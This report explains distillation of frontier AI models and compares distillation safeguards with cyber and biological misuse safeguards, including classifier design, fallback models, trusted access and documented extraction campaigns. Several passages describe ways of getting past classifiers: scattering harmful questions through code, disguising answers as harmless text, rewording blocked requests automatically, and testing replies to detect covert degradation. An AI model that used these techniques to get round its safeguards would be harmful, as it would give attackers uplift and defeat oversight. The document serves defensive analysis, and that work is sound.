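# Safeguards against distillation of frontier AI models, compared with cyber and biological misuse safeguards

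## What distillation is, and how a provider can respond to a risky request

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker, and it gains part of the teacher's ability for much less than that ability cost to build. Companies routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading American developers, have accused Chinese competitors of distilling theirs without permission, through ordinary paid access.

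The same developers also guard against customers who want help breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Whether the concern is distillation or this kind of misuse, a provider that distrusts a request can refuse it openly, or answer it but secretly make the answer less useful. Open refusal is the usual safeguard against cyber and biological misuse, while secretly degrading answers has found official support as a safeguard against distillation.

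### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three Google researchers working on image and speech recognition. Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy, but running many models for every user costs too much. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small model could be trained to imitate such a group's predictions. Hinton and colleagues generalised the technique.

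They started from the observation that a trained model gives a probability to every possible answer, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, a model might give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student trained on these probabilities, rather than only on the label "car", learns which things resemble which, and so something about how the teacher generalises.

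The trouble is that probabilities close to zero barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ (a logit) for each answer $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At $T=5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is unchanged, but the student can now see it.

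The student trains on a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \lambda\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities, $y$ is the correct label, if known, and $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when $q$ matches $p$. The label term usually works best with a small weight. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the soft term by a factor of roughly $T^2$. Multiplying that term by $T^2$ offsets this, so changing the temperature leaves the balance between the terms roughly the same.

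On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, the examples used for distillation included no 3s. After the researchers corrected one number, the smaller network's bias against answering "3", it still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test correctly, because the large network's probabilities for other digits contained some information about 3s.

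### Learning from text alone

An outside customer of a commercial language model sends a prompt through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet, and gets text back. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, but the customer usually receives only the token the model picked.

That is enough to train on. The student takes the teacher's text as if it were any other text and learns to predict each next word:

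$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the teacher's word at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the words before it. There is no softening and no list of alternatives. But each answer is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, and over enough draws this loss averages out to the soft-target term above at temperature 1, provided the provider samples at that temperature. So volume can partly make up for the missing probabilities, which is one reason distillers send so many requests.

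Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), defines distillation in this setting as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Stanford's Alpaca model was an early demonstration, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers support, describes distillers who have the teacher model grade answers and explain its grading, and then train on the explanation.

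How far a distiller gets depends on its resources and its access to the model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by its query budget, its data budget and how it interacts with the API. The Frontier Model Forum adds computing power for training the student model. Toner points out that distillation lets a rival speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, whereas stealing the original would require obtaining its weights, the file of numbers that make up the model.

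### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Current models often work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies typically hide the full text, called the reasoning trace, from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

A student model can learn more from a training example that includes the working. If a word problem is followed only by "42", the student has just the answer to predict and no hint of how to reach it. Including the working gives it hundreds of tokens to predict, most of them a short step from what came before.

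In one test, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measures the difference between small open models trained on a teacher's full traces and those trained only on its final answers. The test uses two mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and the harder MATH.

| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
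|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The gap is very large on the easy problems, but on the hard ones it is close to zero for the weakest student, presumably because that model could not learn from the working. These figures probably overstate what a distiller loses when a provider hides the trace, because a commercial model's visible reply normally includes some explanation as well as the final number.

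*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) is closer to the commercial case. Its teacher was GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that shows its replies but not its reasoning. One student trained on the replies alone, and another trained on the same replies plus reasoning traces that a separate model had reconstructed from them without seeing the originals. Adding the reconstructed traces raised scores by 8.93 points on GSM8K and 6.40 on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. So reasoning helps even when the student has the full reply, but a distiller who cannot get the original reasoning can produce a partial substitute.

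*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI compared student models trained on exact reasoning traces with students trained on high-level summaries. The students with exact traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks. This supports showing users a summary instead of the trace, at least as a partial measure.

However, according to *Beyond the Answer* (2026), skipped steps, padding or an unfamiliar style can make a trace poor training material even when it ends in the right answer. A defender might therefore alter the text so that people can still use it but it is no longer useful for training a student model. Libon and colleagues call such methods output perturbation defences.

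### When distillation is legitimate, and why developers resist the rest

The loss functions above are the same whether or not the original model's owner permits distillation. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, Toner notes, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research, which most people in the field accept as long as the result does not compete with the original. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive open-source licence. The US government makes a similar distinction. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the presidential technology adviser Michael Kratsios praises legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation and condemns large-scale, covert distillation.

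Illicit distillation means distilling a teacher model without its developer's permission, usually through many accounts. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum call it "adversarial distillation", and Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks". Developers give two reasons for resisting it.

One is commercial. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a competitor can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. The Decoder cites an estimate by US authorities that American laboratories lose billions of dollars in revenue a year to distillation. How much distillation improves the student models is disputed. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that public information did not settle the question, and that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. Five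 months later, a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of those companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence of how much the companies want the data but weaker evidence of how much it improved their models.

The other reason is safety, which Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) lists first. Distillation lets companies build models near the frontier (close to the most capable in existence), and companies have released such models without matching safeguards. Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that training on a teacher's outputs transfers its capabilities but not its safeguards. This is plausible because many safeguards are separate systems around the teacher,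 which leave nothing in its answers for a student to copy, and because a distiller can delete any refusals from the training data. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without a provider monitoring its use.

Still, the safety and commercial reasons for preventing distillation don't always apply together. If a rival distilled Claude, Anthropic's model, and then added excellent safeguards, most of the safety concern would go away but the commercial concern would remain. And a dangerous open model would be just as dangerous if it had been built without distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes distillation as a safety issue. It is fair to keep in mind that the company also has revenue at stake, though a commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong.

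### Cyber and biological misuse

The central concept for these risks is uplift, which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) uses to mean the boost in capability that AI gives to a malicious actor. Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with the model and what the same person could do without it, using search engines, textbooks and other available models. A reply that repeats a textbook may provide almost no uplift, even if it sounds alarming. Researchers can estimate uplift with uplift studies, which Meserole describes as measuring how a model affects the performance of human operators.

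The answer depends on whose performance one measures, because a model might help an amateur a lot and an expert only a little. Toner notes that developers' own risk documents name both sophisticated cyber operations and bioterror attacks by amateurs. Where to set the threshold is also contested. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* criticizes Anthropic's revised threshold for help with novel pathogens, arguing that the lack of a Nobel-calibre virologist is only one barrier among many and that a well-funded state would have a chance with second-tier virologists.

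Uplift also links these risks to distillation. Once a capable model without safeguards is free to download, a refusal from the safeguarded original hinders an attacker less, because the attacker has a better alternative than before.

The other concept is dual use, which means that the same knowledge can serve legitimate and harmful ends. When an AI agent finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, defenders need the result to write a patch, but attackers can use it too. Models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are staged hacking exercises, rose from 27% to 76% between its August and November 2025 models. Biology has the same problem, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may both need to know how a virus infects cells. Because the wording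 of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, any system that flags risky requests will also catch legitimate ones. Developers have therefore set up trusted-access programmes, which give vetted defenders more of a model's cyber capability.

Distillation is even harder to spot in a single request. A distiller's prompt may ask only for careful data analysis. In Anthropic's example, such a prompt looks suspicious only when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Blocking one of these prompts achieves almost nothing because a single answer, unlike a working exploit, does little harm by itself.

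### Five responses

The visible responses to a flagged request are to refuse it or fall back to a weaker model. The classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are a prominent example of this approach. Both responses let the attacker see that the request was flagged, so someone seeking an exploit can reword it until it gets through, and a distiller can discard the weaker model's answers.

A provider can reveal less to everyone, typically by hiding the reasoning trace. This doesn't require identifying suspicious users, but it makes the service less useful for all users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong.

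A provider can also degrade the answer without telling the user, by rewriting the text or by intervening inside the model with steering vectors and similar methods. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. They also report that distillers test the quality of the responses they receive to detect such countermeasures, so they may discover the change. A user flagged by mistake is less likely to run such tests.

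Finally, the provider can act against the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates misuse, identifies who is behind it when the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. A ban may stop a distiller only briefly, because the networks that resell access replace banned accounts with new ones.

| Response | What the user sees | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
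| Refuse | A message declining the request | This request tripped the safeguard, so try another wording |
| Fall back to a weaker model | An answer, with notice that a weaker model wrote it | The same, and which answers to leave out of a training set |
| Reveal less to everyone | The final answer, with a summary of the reasoning or none | That the trace is hidden, but not whether the provider suspects anything |
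| Degrade the answer without notice | An answer that looks normal | Nothing directly; quality tests or a comparison between accounts may expose the change |
| Act on the account | A restriction or a ban | That the provider has caught this account, but not necessarily what gave it away |

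## How refuse-or-reroute safeguards work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought this kind of model too disruptive for any existing safeguard, and only a handful of organisations could use it. The release depended on new classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests in restricted areas and stop Fable 5 from answering them. In most cases Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

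### One flagged request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for a working browser exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw in a web browser. A low-compute detector that runs on all traffic flags the exchange and passes it to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with Fable 5, sets out what happens after a block, which depends on how the user reached the model.

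In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the most recent Opus model answers, and the app shows which model answered. By default, the API blocks the request without falling back to another model and returns a reason for the refusal, including a machine-readable category. Developers can write code that sends the request to another model, or they can turn on server-side fallback, which makes Anthropic's servers pass the request to a designated model and record the switch in the response. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and customers cannot change this, but the system emits an event each time.

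The different defaults make sense because a person using an app can read the notice and decide how far to trust the answer, while a program would carry on with the weaker answers unless its developer had programmed it to check. A company that had tested its product on Fable 5 might not notice for weeks that another model was answering some requests. But the readable category also lets an attacker automate the rewording of blocked requests.

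The classifier doesn't always flag a session at the start. ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable 5, after an average of 27 turns in sessions that could last 300. The stronger model can therefore do some of the work before the classifier flags the session. Those early turns probably achieved little, because Anthropic reports in its launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber evaluations in a mode that blocked flagged responses.

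Flagged requests fall back to Opus, with one exception. Anthropic says on its support site that some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from any model. This is probably because Opus, though weaker, would still produce reasoning traces that are valuable as training material.

### What the classifiers cover

The new classifiers covered four areas at launch, according to the system card and the launch announcement.

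| Area | What the classifier flagged at launch | What Anthropic wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploit writing and other offensive work, such as scouting a target or moving from one machine to the next | Easier and cheaper cyberattacks |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on these subjects | Help for well-resourced groups doing dangerous research |
| Distillation | Requests that look like part of an attempt to copy the model | Near-frontier models released without safeguards |
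| Frontier AI development | Narrow technical work, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips | Faster progress by developers without comparable safeguards |

The classifier for AI development initially triggered a hidden intervention, which Anthropic replaced with visible fallback within days.

Much legitimate cybersecurity work is dual use, so Anthropic did not want to block every cybersecurity request. It trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of use, which IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication, lists as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers are meant to block the first two. Prohibited uses include ransomware, malware development, data theft and destructive sabotage.

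Low-risk dual-use requests are harder to categorize. They overlap considerably with what Anthropic calls the safety margin, meaning requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier flags anyway in case they are harmful. Someone doing ordinary defensive work may therefore get an answer from Fable 5 to one question and from Opus to the next.

Anthropic uses two layers of classifiers for biology and chemistry. The older layer, used on all its recent frontier models, blocks a narrow set of questions related to chemical and biological weapons. The classifier added for Fable 5 covers a much wider range, including a chemist's ordinary questions, but sends them to a less capable model instead of blocking them. The older classifiers should still block requests for help with a weapon, whichever model receives them.

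The distillation classifier has to recognise a distillation campaign rather than a subject. Anthropic does not explain in its launch announcement which signals the classifier uses. This is understandable, as distillers could use a list of signals to disguise their traffic, but outsiders have much less to examine than they do with the published cyber categories.

### Why the coverage is so broad

Anthropic argues for a broad classifier, even though a narrower one would annoy fewer people, because of the uplift that Mythos-class models could give an attacker. This help is valuable, for example to criminals who could profit from cyberattacks, so Anthropic expects determined attempts to get around the safeguards. People with a financial reason to disguise their requests would soon get past a classifier that recognises only the most obvious ones.

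Another difficulty in biology is that dangerous work can look exactly like medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker who knows the field can ask questions that sound as if they come from a similar project.

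Tests of the model itself also support going beyond the old, narrow biology classifier. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities can substitute for the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats the model behind Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

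The strongest evidence for worrying about CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. The biologists were plant disease specialists on three teams and general microbiologists on the other three. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are far too few to establish that, and a biologist's skill at working with the model may have mattered as much as knowledge of fungi. Still, if the model even greatly reduced the specialists' advantage, a classifier that only blocks recipes for known weapons targets the wrong kind of help.

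In another test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models, which had no explicit training for the task, did better than specialised protein models. This ability could help gene therapy, but it could also help someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

The remaining reason is that Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 sooner. It said at launch that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to do so, and it later estimated that waiting for much better ones would have taken weeks or months. The broad coverage therefore reflected the safeguards' lack of precision more than the danger of any particular question. This tradeoff was good for programmers but bad for biologists, who got very little access to the new model.

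### Why a weaker model instead of a refusal

Anthropic says it uses fallback to improve the user's experience. An answer from Opus 4.8, a highly capable model, is much better than none. This matters more when the classifier is broader, because more of the people it stops have done nothing wrong.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Even with a classifier this accurate, more than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless, so refusing them all would block many legitimate users.

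Fallback would still be a poor idea if it gave attackers what they wanted, which depends on the capability gap between the two models. The system card gives both models' scores on several cyber tests. The Mythos 5 scores are for the model behind Fable 5 with its safeguards off.

| Test | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
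| ExploitBench | Share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model gained at least the ability to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Handing a request to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, but very little of the ability to reproduce a known flaw. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently fire on such tasks and the two models then perform almost identically.

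I think refusing the request protects nobody as long as anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, which is a stronger claim about attackers than Anthropic makes.

The attacker can open Opus 4.8 and ask again. But this argument compares Fable 5 only with what Anthropic already sells. If Opus 4.8 is itself too helpful to attackers, fallback doesn't fix that. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, and Anthropic directs people with dual-use security work to a verification programme for access to it, so a flagged request may fail again there.

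The same reasoning applies to distillation, but the protection is weaker because answers from Opus 4.8 are also useful training data. A distiller who gets them instead still gains something, though no more than by sending the same prompts to Opus directly.

### How the classifiers work

The design goes back to Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generated artificial training examples from these rules and trained two classifiers on them, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers.

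In testing, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks, or techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But it required 23.7% more computing, and the system refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Each classifier also checked only half of the conversation, which was a structural weakness.

Attackers could exploit this in two ways. They could break a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, scatter the pieces through a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. Or they could have the model disguise its answer, such as by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the text appears to be about food to a classifier that checks only the answer.

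Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more computing power. Running it on every conversation would have been expensive, and nearly all conversations are harmless.

The next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, therefore checks everything cheaply and only doubtful cases thoroughly. The cheap check is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them:

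$$s = w \cdot h + c$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and $c$ is a constant. If the score $s$ is above a threshold, the system escalates the exchange. The model computes $h$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Escalation is not refusal, and this is what makes the arrangement work. Suppose the probe escalates 2% of harmless exchanges and the larger classifier flags 2.5% of those. Only 0.05% of harmless exchanges end in a block:

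$$0.02 \times 0.025 = 0.0005$$

If the larger classifier uses 30% as much computing as the model itself, running it on 2% of traffic adds about 0.6% to the total. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to Anthropic's. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 1% extra computing if applied to Claude Opus 4.0.

The multiplication also lowers the share of attacks stopped, because the system stops an attack only if the probe escalates it and the larger classifier then flags it. If the probe misses 5% of attacks, improving the larger classifier will not recover them. The probe should therefore escalate even on weak evidence, which is acceptable because users do not see unnecessary escalations.

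Anthropic also found that the probe and the larger classifier detect different things, so the final decision combines their outputs. It argues that a probe is harder to fool because attackers have much less control over the model's activations than over its wording. That is plausible, but attackers have also had far more practice manipulating text than activations.

Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow this design. Anthropic started with examples of prohibited cyber exchanges and added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it feared most. It then used automated attackers to generate new jailbreak attempts and added these to the training data over several rounds. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it regards these as the main route to widespread abuse.

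Claude Opus 5, a later model, uses the same arrangement for cybersecurity, falling back to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory, search results and connected tools, and any of these can trigger a fallback. A programmer who hadn't asked about security could therefore lose the stronger model because an agent opened a folder containing old exploit code.

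Developers can make such a classifier less intrusive by raising its threshold, but this lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. They can also train a better classifier, which is harder but can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic did this for its August 2026 biology update. It rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 should now handle most questions about lab results and symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model.

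### Access for vetted users

The people most inconvenienced by these safeguards often have the best reasons to use the model. Anthropic addresses this with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. At launch, Anthropic gave access to the cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, through which it had already shared an earlier Mythos model.

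Anthropic lifts the safeguards by subject. Glasswing partners got a model without the cyber safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. This limits the damage from a stolen or misused account, which would give access to only one set of restricted capabilities.

The arrangement has since become more formal. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Members of the biology programme still have safeguards, but more permissive ones. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described another route. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all customers on Anthropic's Enterprise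 plan. It lets them use the stronger model for this defensive task but not for other requests.

Under trusted access, a provider judges the person or organisation making a request instead of the request itself. This is often easier, because the provider can verify a hospital laboratory's identity more readily than it can infer the purpose of a single question about a virus. But trusted access favours established institutions over independent researchers, and it does not protect against a vetted user who turns out to be dishonest.

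Since Fable and Mythos share their weights, the capabilities that the classifiers block are still in the model. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so they would not prevent misuse of stolen weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example through such a theft, but it does not think that such states are currently prioritising this.

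### Thirty days of records

Even a good classifier can miss an attack that is recognizable only across many conversations. Someone looking for a jailbreak might try hundreds of slightly different prompts from a dozen accounts, and a distiller might collect a training set through many more. Anthropic therefore announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms.

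The company says it will use the records only for safety, which includes finding new jailbreaks, detecting attacks that run across many requests and identifying false positives. It will not train new models on them. It logs every time a person looks at the records, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

This change mattered to businesses with confidential material, some of which have zero data retention arrangements, meaning Anthropic keeps none of their data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with zero retention. Their requests still pass through the classifiers, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search if it later discovers a new kind of attack.

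### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch. Fable 5 returned with a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 followed in September. Its safeguards allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, so its safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

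Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names still refer to one underlying model and that Mythos is available through the recently expanded verification programmes. In most Claude applications, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 and flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. API customers have to set up fallback themselves.

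Cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has released newer Opus models and its rule in June was to use the most recent one. The rule probably changed because sending a dangerous request to Opus 5.5 would reduce the capability available to the user only slightly. On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scores 81.3%.

A fallback model has to be weak enough to be safe, so it cannot improve as fast as the model it replaces. In June, a user whose harmless request triggered the cyber classifier got the next-best model, but by November the fallback was a model that several newer ones had overtaken. Unless the classifiers become more precise, users with wrongly flagged requests will lose more capability with each new release.

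The comparison table on the Fable 5.2 page lists GPT-6 Cyber for OpenAI's result on one cybersecurity test and GPT-6 Astra for its other results. OpenAI evidently has a separate cyber model too, but its name doesn't show who can use it or what happens to a flagged request on the general model.

Anthropic's documents are good evidence of how it intends to treat a flagged request, and customers can check much of this in the notices and API responses. The documents are weaker evidence that the classifiers flag the right requests. For example, nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in the launch evaluations where Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks.

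## Distillation campaigns on live services and the defences deployed against them

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and an answer, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. The companies were well funded and had good reason to avoid detection, which makes their campaigns a more realistic test of a provider's defences than most launch evaluations.

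### What developers observed

The three campaigns differed greatly in size.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods; metadata that led to particular researchers |
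| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap |

MiniMax sent almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, sent about 1%. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

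Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But its post includes neither the underlying records nor any reply from the accused companies. The link to each company looks like the stronger part of the case, because a match between a request's metadata and a senior employee's profile has few innocent explanations.

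The purpose of the requests is harder to establish. An engineer who uses Claude through a proxy to write ordinary software also breaks Anthropic's terms and produces exchanges about agentic coding. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. The DeepSeek traffic, though the smallest, is perhaps the clearest case because it included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric. Programmers rarely need such grades in bulk, but a company that trains models by reinforcement learning does.

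OpenAI told Congress in the same month that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models. On September 30, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which had begun in early July. The busiest days were July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI concluded that people connected with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign.

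Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning without identifying who ran it, according to *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), a paper by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank.

By September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI were making similar accusations against six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's threat intelligence report that month named seven laboratories, including Zhipu, which uses the name Z.AI abroad. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Zhipu was developing its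 GLM-5.3 model at the time, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

Several organisations report the same behaviour, so large campaigns very likely took place. Their reports are not fully independent, though, because the companies exchange information about distillers and the agencies probably relied heavily on what the companies gave them.

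### How much distillation contributes to rival models

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good solutions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that the extracted data would exceed this by orders of magnitude even after being divided among the three companies.

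That is an overstatement. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, and the real split was far from equal. If Lambert's average holds for all three campaigns, the amounts are roughly these:

| Company | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
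| MiniMax | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |

The comparison therefore fails for DeepSeek, whose model it uses as the reference point. It could still be roughly right for the other two companies, and DeepSeek may have collected more than Anthropic detected. But raw output is usually less useful per token than a finished training set, from which a developer has removed the failures and duplicates.

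Counting tokens may also miss the most valuable use of a teacher. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answer $y$ to a problem $x$, something assigns the answer a score $r(x,y)$, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its simplest form, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log q(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

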